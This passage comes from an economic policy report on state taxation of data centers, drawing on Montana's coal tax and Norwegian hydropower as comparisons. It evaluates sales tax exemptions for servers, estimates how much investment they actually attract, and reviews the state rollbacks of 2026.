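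The old building still gives the company a reason to stay, because moving the servers means paying for a new building. That would cost $100 million a year, or 3.3 percent of the value of the servers. If another state had an equally good site, no tax and no wait for power, the company would gain by moving once its current state taxed servers at more than 3.3 percent a year. A long wait for power in the other state would raise that limit. But a state that charges the full 3.3 percent takes the normal return on the building, so companies may not build another one there.

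### Montana's coal tax

States have charged much higher taxes on resources that cannot move. In 1975, Montana raised its coal tax from about 34 cents a ton to as much as 30 percent of the sale price. The state had about a quarter of the country's known coal and more than half of its low-sulfur coal, which federal environmental laws had made more valuable. In *History of the Coal Tax*, Towe (2020) recalls sponsoring the bill and telling fellow legislators about a similar 30 percent bill in North Dakota. Montana's bill passed, but coal companies and electric cooperatives defeated North Dakota's.

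Four coal producers and eleven out-of-state utilities sued for refunds, and their case, *Commonwealth Edison v. Montana*, reached the US Supreme Court in 1981. They argued that Montana was making outsiders pay, since 90 percent of its coal went to other states. They also expected to show that coal mining cost the state and its communities perhaps 2 cents a ton in public services, while the tax raised more than $2 a ton.

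The justices upheld Montana's coal tax by six votes to three, according to the opinions on the legal website FindLaw. Under an earlier decision, a state may tax an activity that has a substantial connection to it if the tax is fairly apportioned among states, does not discriminate against interstate commerce and is fairly related to the services the state provides. The majority found no discrimination because Montana charged the same rate wherever the coal went. It also refused to compare the revenue with the cost of services, leaving the level of the tax to state legislatures and, if necessary, Congress. The dissenters wanted a trial on whether the tax was excessive. The decision helps a state whose data centers mostly serve outsiders, provided it taxes data centers that serve its own residents at the same rate.

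The dissent also describes how Montana took advantage of commitments buyers had already made. Legislators noted that utilities had agreed to buy most of the coal then in production under long-term contracts, and would have to pay the tax on top of the price. They thought some new contracts might go to Wyoming, where the tax was lower, but that Montana and North Dakota had too much coal for buyers to ignore. Coal's share of Montana's tax revenue rose from 0.4 percent in 1972 to 11.4 percent in the year after the tax increase. Half of the coal tax revenue now goes into a permanent trust fund, which Towe puts at more than $1 billion.

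When a state is allowed to tax outsiders, how much of the tax it can make them pay depends on its share of the market, as McLure (1981) explains in *Tax Exporting and the Commerce Clause*. In the simplest case, buyers need a fixed amount and producers everywhere can expand at constant cost. A state with a third of national output can then pass on only a third of its tax through higher prices. If three such states adopt the same tax, buyers pay all of it. Under the same assumptions, a state with 5 percent of the country's computing would pass on only 5 percent of a tax on servers.

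Even coal states lose revenue when they compete. Kolstad and Wolak (1983), in *Competition in Interregional Taxation*, simulated the market for coal from Montana and Wyoming. According to a summary of their results in *The relative ability to tax coal in the western states* (Fain 1995), Montana would tax coal at 27 percent and Wyoming at 33 percent if each tried to maximize its own revenue, while the two would charge 87 percent if they cooperated on a single rate. If they competed, they would collect only 62 percent of the most they could raise together. A related conference paper, *Competitive interstate taxation of western coal* (1983), concluded that actual taxes were close to the competitive level.

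The rates depend heavily on the model. Fain also describes a model by Alt, Baumann and Zimmerman in which the two states would each charge 7.5 percent if they competed and 62.5 percent if they cooperated. When the researchers gave future revenue more weight, the competitive rates rose to 25 percent for Wyoming and 27.5 percent for Montana. Both teams still found that competition between just two states kept taxes far below what the coal could bear.

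Montana later lowered its 30 percent rate. After energy prices fell in the early 1980s, western states that depended on oil and coal revenue turned to tax cuts, according to Headwaters Economics' *Coal Extraction Revenue and Spending* (2017). Montana began in 1985 with a one-third tax credit for coal sold under new or extended contracts. The credit reduced the tax on sales that Montana might lose to other states, while coal sold under existing contracts was still taxed at the full rate.

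A 1987 law went further, according to Verdon (1988) in *Monitoring the Response*. It would halve the maximum rate to 15 percent by 1991 if companies produced and sold 32.2 million tons of Montana coal in fiscal 1988, which they did in less than ten months. The Northern Miner's *Faced with budget crunches, western states treat miners kindly* reported that Montana and North Dakota were trying to draw production away from Wyoming. But Verdon thought the real test would come at least five years later, when existing contracts began to expire.

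Montana still had the highest combined rate of taxes and royalties (payments to the coal's owner) among six western states in 2013–2015, at just over 11 percent, according to Headwaters Economics. Yet Wyoming collected $948 million of the $1.17 billion that the six states raised from coal in fiscal 2016. Taxes alone may not explain Wyoming's large share, because the states' coal differs in quality and in the cost of mining and transporting it.

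Montana's coal contracts protected its tax much as a finished building protects a tax on data centers. But Montana waited ten years before it offered its first tax credit, whereas a company may choose a new location for its servers after three. Another difference is that the coal remained in Montana after the contracts ended.

The coal tax was also a small part of what the final customer paid. At a Senate Finance Committee hearing on a bill to limit such taxes, a speaker defending Wyoming's tax said it made up 1 to 2 percent of the cost of electricity from Wyoming coal. Servers make up a much larger share of the cost of AI computing, so a high tax on them would give customers and cloud companies more reason to look elsewhere.

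### Norwegian hydropower

Norway taxes its larger hydropower plants at an effective rate of 45 percent on profit above the normal return, in addition to the ordinary 22 percent corporate tax. Owners can deduct new investment immediately, as under a cash-flow tax, so the 45 percent tax does little to discourage them from building. Municipalities that host the plants also collect property taxes and license fees, and can buy some of the power at cost.

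Such high rates are possible because mountains and rainfall make power cheap to produce at sites the owner cannot reproduce elsewhere, and because a dam can last for generations. A data center next to a dam shares this advantage only if it pays less for the power than other buyers would. If the dam's owner charges the full market price, the rent goes to the owner, and a state can tax that rent without giving the data center a reason to move its servers.

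## How strongly data centers respond to state taxes

Economists can't observe a data center's location rent directly, so they look at what companies do when taxes change. Most of the evidence on data centers concerns sales tax exemptions for servers. The but-for share is the fraction of exempted investment that would not have come without the exemption. Official estimates of this share for data centers range from 24 to 90 percent. A state can make money on an exemption at the top of that range but loses a great deal at the bottom.

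### The break-even share

Suppose a company buys $1 billion of equipment in a state with a 5.75 percent sales tax. An exemption saves the company $57.5 million (s). The project brings the state $20 million in other taxes (T), such as income tax on construction workers' wages.

Now suppose N projects like this use the exemption, and the but-for share is b. With the exemption, the state collects T from every project. Without it, only (1 − b) × N projects come, but each of them pays s + T. The state gains from the exemption if

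N × T > (1 − b) × N × (s + T)

which simplifies to

b > s / (s + T)

With the numbers above, the state breaks even when the but-for share is 57.5/77.5, or about 74 percent. If ten projects use the exemption, the state collects $200 million. If the but-for share is 80 percent, only two of the ten would have come without the exemption, and they would have paid $155 million, so the state gains $45 million. If the share is 30 percent, seven would have come and would have paid $542.5 million, so the state loses $342.5 million.

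The answer also depends on whose taxes are counted. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia*, a 2024 review for the state's legislature, calculated that a data center with $150 million of computer equipment would pay between $0.4 million and $10.8 million in property tax over five years, depending on the Virginia county. A 6 percent sales tax on the same equipment would raise $9 million. Counting only these two taxes, the break-even share is 96 percent in the county that collects least and 45 percent in the one that collects most. Because the state bears most of the cost of the exemption and the county keeps the property tax, an exemption can raise a county's revenue while the state loses money.

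### Where the official estimates come from

The highest estimate comes from *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019), by Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC). JLARC could not observe where companies would have gone without the exemption, so it based its estimate on the exemption's value. It calculated that value as 21 percent of the data centers' operating costs over 20 years and compared it with a scale that the economist Timothy Bartik had developed from incentives across the country. The scale gave a but-for share of "up to 90 percent." JLARC warned that this method ignored other reasons for choosing a site, but still assumed the full 90 percent when it estimated the exemption's benefits.

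The 21 percent figure appears to leave out most of what a data center costs. If $400 million in tax savings is 21 percent of operating costs, those costs are about $1.9 billion. By 2017 the same data centers had also invested about $11.6 billion, much of it in equipment that the exemption covers. The tax savings are only about 3 percent of the two amounts combined. By JLARC's figures, the exemption cost 53 times as much per job as the average Virginia incentive ($223,125 against $4,189), but only about 1.4 times as much per dollar invested. Scaling by operating costs will therefore exaggerate the effect on an industry that spends most of its money on equipment.

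JLARC also interviewed data center companies. In 2019 all of them said the exemption had decided their choice between sites with similar costs. In 2024 they all agreed that letting it expire would hurt Virginia, and said they would then build there only what was "absolutely necessary." These companies know their own business best, but they also benefit if legislators believe them. In its later report, JLARC gives no but-for share and says the exemption's exact importance is impossible to determine. It does report that about 90 percent of the industry uses the exemption, a different measure that is easy to confuse with the earlier estimate.

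Hardee, Hill and Shepherd (2022) then applied the 90 percent figure to Georgia in *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, a University of Georgia study for the state's auditors. They adopted it because so few companies had used Georgia's exemption that the state could not release their tax data. They added that the figure fitted the view of industry sources that a missing incentive can "kill the deal."

Three years later, the same institute had records for 34 Georgia data centers and a commercial national database. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025) estimated the but-for share at 30 percent. Its fixed-effects regression used changes within each state over time, which removes permanent differences between states, such as climate. It also controlled for electricity rates, the supply of workers and wages.

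This is better evidence than a borrowed assumption, but it has weaknesses. The database did not record employment, so Justice and Shepherd estimated it from floor space, using staffing levels in Georgia. Floor space is a poor guide to AI investment, because a room of AI chips can cost many times as much as a room of ordinary servers. Justice and Shepherd also report the 30 percent figure without a margin of error.

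A harder problem is that states do not adopt exemptions at random. Virginia passed its first one in 2008 to attract a particular data center. If a state passes an exemption just as a project is about to arrive, the regression will count the project as an effect of the exemption, even if the company would have come anyway. The regression may instead understate the exemption's effect if the state acts because its industry is falling behind.

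Justice and Shepherd (2025), in *Tax Expenditure Evaluation*, applied the same method to Minnesota and found that the but-for share fell from 50 percent in the early years of the exemption to 24 percent recently. They attribute the decline to other states adopting exemptions or making them easier to get.

Minnesota would not necessarily risk less by repealing its exemption now that its neighbors have exemptions too. In the standard model's worked example, with a 2 percent subsidy instead of a tax, a state that offers the subsidy alone has $12 billion of capital and would lose $2 billion of it, or 17 percent, by ending the subsidy. If every state offers the subsidy, each has $10 billion, and a state that ends its own still loses $2 billion, which is 20 percent. An exemption that every state offers attracts no extra capital to any of them, but a state that drops it alone becomes more expensive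 than the rest. The 24 percent figure may therefore understate what Minnesota would lose by acting alone, and overstate what it would lose if its neighbors repealed their exemptions too.

### Rechecking the losses

All four evaluations, including the two that assume a 90 percent but-for share, report that the exemption costs the state more than it brings in. This is partly because they subtract the sales tax on every exempt purchase, even though a project that came only because of the exemption would otherwise have paid the state nothing. The table recalculates each result with the break-even formula, using the studies' own figures for state revenue.

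| Evaluation | But-for share | Break-even share | Reported result | Recalculated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, average for 2010–2017 | 90% | 55% | −$14.5 million | +$33 million |
| Georgia, forecast for 2025 made in 2022 | 90% | 75% | −$35 million | +$10 million |
| Georgia, estimate for 2025 made in 2025 | 30% | 77% | −$433 million | −$290 million |
| Minnesota, 2024 | 24% | 82% | −$54 million | −$49 million |

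If the but-for share (the share of investment that would not have come without the exemption) were 90 percent, Virginia's exemption would have paid for itself. At 30 percent, with the same tax figures, the state would have lost about $24 million a year. In its 2024 report, JLARC estimates that the state gets back 48 cents for each dollar of the exemption, down from 72 cents in 2019. If the newer figure also assumes a 90 percent but-for share, the share needed to break even has risen to about 65 percent.

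The table corrects the Minnesota row because Justice and Shepherd seem to have counted revenue from every project. They write that they reduced the additional tax revenue by the but-for share, but from 2011 to 2016, the revenue they report from construction stays near 4.5 percent of all data center construction activity, even as the but-for share falls. If they did make the reduction, the exemption still lost Minnesota $37 million, and its break-even share was 53 percent.

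The true break-even shares are probably higher than these. The Georgia and Minnesota studies rely on an input-output model, which traces spending from one industry to the next. Jobs in such models usually count as new, but an electrician who wires a data center might otherwise have wired a hospital, in which case the state would have collected her income tax anyway.

Both studies also compare the exemption's effect on the state's economy with the effect of spending the money instead. In Georgia, each dollar of lost revenue added $2.86 to the economy, compared with $1.32 if the state had collected and spent it. In Minnesota, each dollar added 98 cents, compared with $1.19 from state spending. Much of the difference between the states comes from timing. Georgia was in the middle of a building boom, while construction in Minnesota had peaked in 2013 and the state kept losing sales tax as companies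 replaced their equipment. Georgia's return could also fall once its boom ends.

### Evidence from other industries

Bartik's own review of 30 studies suggests a much lower figure than the one JLARC took from his scale. In *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (2018), he concluded that between 2 and 25 percent of the companies that receive a typical incentive would have decided differently without it.

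Virginia's data center exemption is larger than a typical incentive, but how much larger depends on the measure. If companies respond in proportion to its value per dollar invested, the top of Bartik's range rises from 25 to about 34 percent, close to the estimates for Georgia and Minnesota. If they respond to its value per job, almost every data center would move for the exemption. The first measure makes more sense because a company choosing a site compares the tax with its other costs, and wages are a small part of a data center's costs.

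Slattery's simulation implies a higher share, since about half the companies in it would have gone elsewhere without subsidies. But those companies were large enough that states competed for them, and the simulation removed every state's subsidy at once.

Research on business taxes has better data than research on incentives because states have changed their tax rates many times. Giroud and Rauh (2019), in *State Taxation and the Reallocation of Business Activity*, used confidential census records to follow companies that operate in several states. When a state changed its corporate tax, they compared companies that pay it with businesses whose owners pay personal income tax on the profits instead. Among companies that pay the corporate tax, employment and the number of business sites both had an elasticity of −0.4, meaning that each fell by 0.4 percent for every 1 percent increase in the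 tax rate. Businesses that did not pay the tax did not respond to it, which makes it less likely that something else in the state's economy caused the change. Around half of the effect came from companies moving activity between states.

Suárez Serrato and Zidar (2016), in *Who Benefits from State Corporate Tax Cuts?*, studied how local areas responded over ten-year periods to changes in tax rates and in the rules that decide how much of a company's profit each state can tax. When companies kept 1 percent more of their profit after tax, the number of business sites grew by 3 to 4 percent over the decade. By that estimate, a state that raised its rate from 5 to 6 percent would eventually have 3 to 4 percent fewer sites than if it had kept the lower rate. The two studies measure the tax change differently, so their elasticities are not directly comparable.

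Neither result applies directly to data centers. Giroud and Rauh found that capital responds 36 percent less than employment, which suggests a weak response from an industry that relies mostly on equipment. But they also found the strongest responses in industries that can easily locate anywhere and sell to customers elsewhere, as many data centers can.

The response also depends on the type of tax. If a state taxes a company's profit according to its sales there, moving servers out of the state does not change the bill. But a company can avoid a sales tax on servers by installing them in a state that exempts them. Ignoring interest, a 6 percent sales tax on servers that last three years costs 2 percent of their price per year. That is below the 3.3 percent a year at which the company in the earlier example would abandon its building, so it would pay the tax and keep replacing its servers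 there. It would, however, put its next building in a state that exempts servers if the sites were otherwise equally good. The response to repealing the exemption may therefore look small for several years and then grow.

### A short list of similar sites

The industry bases its case for exemptions on the order in which companies make decisions. According to Justice and Shepherd, companies first rule out regions prone to natural disasters, then look for infrastructure, above all electricity, and consider incentives only when a few sites remain. Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, reports that tax incentives are important but not the first priority. Taxes can still decide the choice if the remaining sites are nearly equal, even when companies consider them last. JLARC's interviews indicate that companies compare the total cost of owning a data center over 15 to 20 years,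 which includes several generations of servers.

In fiscal 2023, Virginia's exemption saved companies $929 million on about $24 billion of investment, or roughly 4 percent. Bahar and Wright put incentives at about 2 percent of hyperscale investment. A 4 percent saving could decide 90 percent of projects only if that many had an alternative site in another state that cost at most 4 percent more. That is hard to believe of Northern Virginia, which has at least two dozen internet exchange points and is close to federal agencies. If the extra cost of the next best site were spread evenly across projects from zero to 13 percent, the same saving would decide about 30 percent of them.

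Electricity prices alone would not create a much larger cost difference between the sites than the tax does. In the earlier example of $1 billion of equipment, the $57.5 million exemption is worth $11.5 million a year if the servers last five years. If they are expensive AI servers that use 30 megawatts around the clock, another state's power would have to be 4.4 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper to make up for the tax. If the same money buys ordinary servers that use 100 megawatts, a difference of 1.3 cents is enough. The more a company spends on chips for each megawatt, the more a sales tax matters compared with the price of power.

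Getting power sooner can matter more than either. The project in the earlier example that earned $60 million a year above its normal return would gain slightly more from each year's head start than from this whole exemption. The industry's argument is therefore convincing only when several states can connect a data center at about the same time.

JLARC found that almost all the main American data center markets are in states that exempt data centers from sales tax or have no sales tax. The exceptions, California and northern New Jersey, are small for markets so close to Silicon Valley and New York's banks. But land near San Francisco and New York would be expensive even with an exemption, which could also explain why those markets are small, so the locations of data centers don't show how strongly they respond to taxes.

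Apple's choice of a data center site in 2009 is just as ambiguous. According to Justice and Shepherd, North Carolina seemed to be the favorite until Apple showed more interest in Virginia. North Carolina's legislature quickly passed a tax break worth an estimated $300 million over three decades, and Apple chose North Carolina. The tax break may have won the project, or Apple may have used Virginia to get a tax break in the state it already preferred. A legislature cannot easily tell which happened, and the company has no reason to reveal it.

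Some tax analysts defend the exemption without relying on any estimate of the share of data center investment it caused. National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies* argues that a server is production equipment, like a metalworking machine, and should not be subject to sales tax. By its count, 46 states automatically exempt manufacturing machinery or have no sales tax, while only two automatically exempt every data center. JLARC agrees that exempting business equipment is consistent with ordinary tax principles.

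This is a good argument against using the sales tax to reach AI rents. The tax falls on every server, whether or not the server earns more than the normal return. But the argument is weaker if the state does not tax the service that the servers produce, because exempting the servers then leaves both the equipment and its output free of sales tax. A state that accepts the argument also still has to decide what else to tax to replace the lost revenue.

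### What the 2026 rollbacks could reveal

Some states cut back their exemptions in 2026, so researchers could measure the response directly by comparing the change in investment there with the change in similar states that kept their exemptions. If the 90 percent estimate is right, new construction should nearly stop in a state that acts alone, whereas most of it should continue if the share is closer to 30 percent. The comparison would be most reliable where a legislature acted for reasons unrelated to the prospects of the state's data center industry, such as a general budget shortfall.

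Announced projects are a poor measure of how data centers respond to a tax, because many may never open. In December 2025, according to Justice and Shepherd, Georgia had 63 active data centers, 35 under construction and 249 that companies had only announced. A developer may announce a project before it has power or a tenant. If it later cancels a project that was already in trouble, it has a reason to blame a new tax, particularly if the legislature might repeal it.

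Even real construction will respond slowly. JLARC reports that a single building takes 12 to 18 months to build and a full campus can take five years or more, so much of what opens in 2027 will reflect decisions made under the old rules. Agreements that protect existing projects delay the effect further. Companies may also rush to qualify before a deadline, which raises investment just before the change and lowers it just after, even if the total stays the same.

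Other factors will also complicate the comparison. Demand for AI computing may keep construction growing after a state cuts its exemption, even if it would have grown faster with the exemption in place. Local opposition or a shortage of power may stop projects that would have gone ahead despite the tax. And if several neighboring states cut their exemptions together, each should lose less than if it had acted alone, so a mild response would not prove that one state could safely repeal its exemption while the others kept theirs.

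Better measures would be the computing capacity that utilities have connected and the value of the servers that companies install, including replacements in old buildings. Florida offers a useful test because it changed its rules for only some data centers. Since August 2025, it has exempted only data centers with at least 100 megawatts of computing load. If the tax affects companies' decisions, Florida should see fewer projects just below 100 megawatts and more just above. Some companies will build bigger to qualify, so projects far below the threshold are better evidence, because their owners can avoid the tax only by building in another state.

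## Sales tax exemptions for servers and their reversal in 2026

Most states charge a sales tax on purchases of goods, plus a use tax at the same rate on goods that a buyer brings in from another state without having paid sales tax, so a company can't avoid the tax by ordering its servers from another state. At Ohio's state rate, which Signal Akron gives as 5.75 percent, the tax on $1 billion of servers is $57.5 million. If the company replaces the servers every three years at the same price, it buys five sets over a building's 15-year life and owes $287.5 million in total.

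An exemption cancels all of these payments, and it often covers more than servers. *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (LeRoy and Tarczynska, 2025) lists building materials, cables, cooling systems and backup generators among the other exempt purchases. The report, written for Good Jobs First, which wants states to end these exemptions, adds that a state's approval usually cancels the local sales tax as well. Georgia's state exemption cost local governments $136 million in 2025.

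### How the exemptions spread

Northern Virginia had an early lead in data centers because internet companies and fiber networks had clustered there. But by the late 2000s it was losing projects to North Carolina and other states with lower taxes, according to the National Taxpayers Union. Virginia responded with an exemption, and other states copied it after seeing how many data centers Virginia attracted. They also copied its use of signed agreements in which a company promises investment and jobs. Officials liked these agreements because they could take credit for specific projects.

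Ohio followed with an exemption in 2013, Georgia in 2018 and Michigan in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break* (2026). WPR, Wisconsin's public radio network, reported the view that the data center industry had come to expect an exemption in any state where it invests heavily. By then exemptions were so common that a state stood out only if it lacked one.

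Bloomberg Tax's *State Tax Incentives for Data Centers in Flux as Concerns Merge* (2026) counted 38 states with some kind of tax incentive for data centers. The National Taxpayers Union also counted 38, but it included the five states with no general sales tax. By its count, 33 states with a sales tax still exempted new data centers' equipment in July 2026.

### Why the cost ran away

Legislators wrote most of the eligibility rules when data centers were much smaller, so nearly every new one qualifies. Georgia never requires an investment of more than $250 million, while Project Sail, a campus proposed southwest of Atlanta, would cost $17 billion. LeRoy and Tarczynska found no state that limited how much tax one company could avoid, or how much the state could lose in a year. A grant program stops when its budget runs out, but an exemption costs the state more as companies buy more. The AI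 boom raised that cost because companies built more data centers and put more expensive chips in each one.

| State | Early forecast for fiscal 2025 | Later figure for fiscal 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | $136 million | About $1.6 billion | 12 |
| Texas | $130 million | $1.0 billion | 8 |
| Virginia | About $100 million | $1.6 billion | 16 |

Ohio's later figure, a loss of $1.6 billion, is the least certain. National Taxpayers Union attributes the figure to complaints from lawmakers, while Argus Media's *Ohio governor pauses data center tax breaks* (2026) puts the loss at more than $1 billion. At the state's 5.75 percent sales tax rate, a $1.6 billion loss implies about $28 billion of exempt purchases in one year, but Fortune (2026) reported about $37 billion of data center investment in Ohio for 2024 and 2025 combined. Both numbers can be right if most of the spending came late,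 if the loss includes local tax, or if the investment total leaves out some equipment.

The later Texas figure is an estimate that the state comptroller published 23 months after the first one. By April 2026, the comptroller's office expected the state to lose $3.2 billion over the next two years, according to *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026).

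Bloomberg Tax puts the cost of Virginia's exemption at about 16 times the early projections. The cost rose partly because the state changed how it measured the exemption. LeRoy and Tarczynska report that Virginia first gave a cost of $81 million for fiscal 2022 and later raised it to $411 million. But most of the growth since then seems to be real, because the state's financial report showed a cost of $733 million for fiscal 2024, and the figure more than doubled the next year.

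Some states still don't know how much revenue they are losing. Bloomberg Tax puts the cost of Georgia's exemption at $625 million in 2026, while Robinson, in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*, puts it at $2.5 billion. Robinson's figure includes local taxes, but those were less than half of Georgia's total in 2025, so they cannot explain a fourfold gap. At least 14 states do not disclose their losses, according to a Good Jobs First investigation that Fortune (2026) cites.

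States have also done little to check whether companies keep their promises. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Texas had audited only 20 of its 138 exempt data centers by July 2026, and that six of the 20 had broken the terms of the exemption. At least four had not created the required jobs.

These totals are not what a state would gain by repealing its exemption. The Texas Comptroller warns that its estimates do not account for how taxpayers would respond. If 30 percent of Ohio's exempt investment came only because of the exemption, the state gave up about $1.1 billion of the $1.6 billion, before counting other taxes. At 90 percent, it gave up $160 million.

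### Repeals, pauses and proposals

In June 2026, about two dozen states were considering cutting back their incentives, according to Bloomberg Tax. Far fewer did so, and press reports often fail to distinguish proposed cuts from enacted ones. *Tax Breaks for Data Centers Are Ending, With More States Revoking Them* (Corbley, 2026) reported that Pennsylvania's legislature had passed a repeal. The House had voted for one by 197 to 5 (City & State Pennsylvania, 2026), and the Senate had passed its own version, but the two chambers never agreed on a bill to send to the governor. *Bipartisan bills set to fail as PA legislature wraps its session* (Caruso, Huangpu and White, 2026) described this result in October, and in November *What to know about Pennsylvania’s data center tax exemption* (Liber, Ramm and colleagues, 2026) still described repeal as only a possibility.

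Sources also disagree about the Georgia bill that Governor Brian Kemp vetoed in 2024. Bloomberg Government calls it a repeal effort, while LeRoy and Tarczynska describe it as a pause for review. New York's one-year moratorium, which began in July 2026, stops the construction of large data centers but does not change their tax exemption.

The table separates laws that narrow an exemption from pauses on new approvals and from proposals.

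| State | Kind of change | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Narrowing | Replacement servers lost their exemption on July 1, 2026; equipment for new data centers kept it |
| | Proposal | The governor wants to end the exemption for new data centers too |
| North Carolina | Narrowing | Electricity became taxable at 7 percent for billing periods starting on or after August 6, 2026; servers stayed exempt |
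| Ohio | Pause by the governor | No new requests after June 1, 2026, until the governor leaves office |
| Illinois | Pause by the governor | No new agreements; those made before July 1, 2026 continue |
| Arizona | Pause by law | No new approvals through 2029 |
| Nebraska | Executive order | Data centers lost access to incentives under the ImagiNE Nebraska Act |
| Georgia | Proposal | The Senate passed a repeal for future projects in March 2026; the exemption was still in force in July |
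| Pennsylvania | Proposal | Each chamber passed a repeal, but neither became law |
| Texas | Proposal | The governor asked for repeal; the legislature meets in January 2027 |
| Michigan | Proposal | Legislators were considering a repeal bill in March 2026; the exemption was still in force in July |
| Indiana | Failed proposal | A repeal bill did not advance in 2026 |
| Virginia | Exemption kept | Legislators added a tax on data centers' electricity instead |

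No state in the table passed a law ending its server exemption for both old and new data centers. Nebraska went furthest toward shutting out the industry, but it did so through an executive order (Nebraska Governor's Office, *Gov. Pillen Signs Executive Order on Data Centers*), which a later governor could withdraw. Georgia made only a token change. Data centers there now owe a tenth of the usual sales tax on $15 million of purchases a year, or $120,000 at an 8 percent rate.

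Washington's law is unusual because it taxes companies that have already built data centers rather than those still choosing a site. Plautz (2026) notes in *Washington state to end some data center tax incentives* that new data centers still qualify for an exemption. About 25 data centers used the exemption for replacement servers in one recent year, according to the Washington Office of Financial Management, and the governor's office expected ending it to raise $60 million a year. Companies had believed that their exemption would last until at least 2048, and the National Taxpayers Union objects that the state changed the terms after they invested. The change also makes the remaining exemption less attractive, because a company that replaces its servers every three years now gets tax relief on only the first of five purchases.

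Governor Bob Ferguson later proposed taxing the first purchase as well. According to Robinson, Ferguson plans to include the proposal in his 2027–29 budget, and it would raise more than $25 million a year if the legislature agrees. That is less than half of what the state expected from taxing replacements. The proposal would therefore raise relatively little money while removing the only part of the exemption that still helps Washington compete for new data centers.

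North Carolina did nearly the opposite. It still exempts servers but taxes the power they use, according to EY's *North Carolina repeals sales and use tax exemption for electricity* (2026). Arizona's budget closed its exemption to new applicants for three years. Priest's *Data centers dominated 2026 session* (2026) links that decision to public opposition to proposed projects. By LeRoy and Tarczynska's figures, the exemption cost Arizona only $19 million in 2024, so lost revenue was probably not the main reason for the closure.

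Governors imposed the pauses in Ohio and Illinois when their legislatures had not settled the matter. Ohio's Mike DeWine, who had vetoed a repeal in 2025, told reporters in August 2026 that his pause would last until he left office, according to WYSU's *DeWine* (2026). In Illinois, JB Pritzker acted after legislators declined to. In *Pritzker hits pause on Illinois data center subsidies*, Kapos (2026) expected this to lead to a showdown in the fall. An electrical workers' union responded that "no governor is a king," according to Miller's *Pritzker unilaterally pauses data center tax break agreements* (2026).

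Pausing an exemption may change little if companies expect the pause to end. A data center that broke ground in Ohio in the summer of 2026 would not need most of its servers until late 2027, and by then a new governor might have restored the exemption.

### Whether servers belong in a sales tax

The main objection to the rollbacks comes from Jared Walczak, who wrote the National Taxpayers Union's paper and an earlier analysis for the Tax Foundation, a research group that favors low taxes on investment. He argues that a sales tax should fall on final consumption. Since nobody buys racks of servers for personal use, he does not consider exempting them a subsidy.

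Taxing servers causes two problems. One is that the state taxes the same product more than once, which economists call pyramiding. Suppose a cloud company pays $6,000 in tax on a server and passes the cost on to a furniture store, which raises its prices enough to recover it. The store's customers pay the $6,000 plus a 6 percent sales tax on it, or another $360. If the store sold groceries instead, its customers would still pay the $6,000, even though most states exempt groceries from sales tax. Other countries' consumption taxes avoid this by taxing only the value that each business adds.

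The other problem, and the one that matters for tax competition, is that a sales tax on manufacturers' equipment is origin-based, so it puts local manufacturers at a disadvantage. A sales tax on the furniture they make does not, because it is destination-based. Charles McLure listed taxes on business purchases among the "nutty" features of state tax systems.

In Walczak's model for the Tax Foundation, a data center with $1 billion of investment and $33 million of annual profit would pay $58.3 million in sales tax in the first year. After that, it would pay an average of $9.7 million a year on replacement equipment, or 29 percent of its profit. Walczak estimates that all taxes combined could take 88.6 percent of its profit over ten years. These percentages are high partly because the profit is only 3.3 percent of the investment. If the data center earned $100 million a year, the sales tax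 on replacements would take about 10 percent of its profit. A data center that replaced its chips more often than the model assumes would pay more.

LeRoy and Tarczynska of Good Jobs First argue that the exemption is a tax abatement under government accounting rules, because a state agrees to give up revenue in return for a company's promise to invest or hire, and that states should publish its cost. They also think that companies as profitable as Amazon and Microsoft do not need it. Matt Brass, a Republican state senator who voted for Georgia's exemption and later led the effort to repeal it, wants data centers to pay "just like everyone else."

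Texas also exempts manufacturers' equipment and materials, at a cost of $11.5 billion a year, several times that of its data center exemption. National Taxpayers Union points out that hardly anyone calls this a tax break. But a company qualifies for the Texas data center exemption only if it uses the whole building itself and invests at least $200 million. Colocation data centers and smaller companies that run their own pay full sales tax on identical servers. The principle that production equipment should be exempt supports relief for all of these companies, not only the largest buyers.

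Walczak accepts this and would exempt every data center automatically. He responds to the complaint that states often fail to tax cloud services by arguing that many of those services are also business inputs. He estimates that free consumer services account for only about 15 percent of what data centers produce, so a tax on all servers would be a clumsy way to reach them.

He is less convincing when he says that unexpectedly fast growth has not "cost" Ohio any revenue. That is true only of data centers that would not have come without the exemption. Ohio would have collected the tax from the others, whether or not it was a good tax. In Georgia, senators wanted to use the money from repeal to cut residents' income taxes, and House members wanted to use it to limit property taxes. A tax on servers may do more economic damage than either of those taxes.

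If a state won't repeal its exemption, LeRoy and Tarczynska recommend capping both the amount each company can save and the total revenue the state can lose in a year. A cap would have prevented the surprises in Ohio and Texas. It would also make the exemption more arbitrary, because a company whose agreement came after the state reached its annual limit would pay tax that its competitors had avoided. Once a company reached its own limit, it would pay full tax on any further servers, so the exemption would no longer encourage it to expand in the state.

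### Retreating at the same time

In the standard model of tax competition, states that raise a tax together keep their capital, while a state that raises it alone loses some. The 2026 changes fall between these cases. Of the seven states with the most data centers by the National Taxpayers Union's count, three (Illinois, Ohio and Arizona) paused their exemptions. California never had one. Virginia, Texas and Georgia still exempt servers, and Virginia and Texas are by far the largest markets.

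Suppose a company has found equally good sites in four states. If three of them end their exemptions, it will build in the fourth and still pay no sales tax. The fourth state benefits because it collects income and property taxes from a project it might not have won, while the company keeps all its bargaining power. Competition for this company eases only if all four states end their exemptions.

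The states that paused are not well placed for this because nearby competitors did not pause. Ohio borders Indiana, Michigan, Pennsylvania and West Virginia, all of which still exempt servers. Illinois borders Indiana, where benefits can last 50 years, and Wisconsin, where they have no time limit, according to the American Economic Liberties Project (2025). Business groups and unions in Ohio warned of this kind of loss when the pause began. If Texas repeals its exemption in 2027, large campuses will lose a major alternative, but that may not matter to a company choosing between Ohio and Indiana.

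Companies will have to pay the sales tax if all their good sites are in states that have scaled back their exemptions. Companies whose location rent at one site exceeds the tax will also have to pay, but a state could have taxed them without waiting for other states to act.

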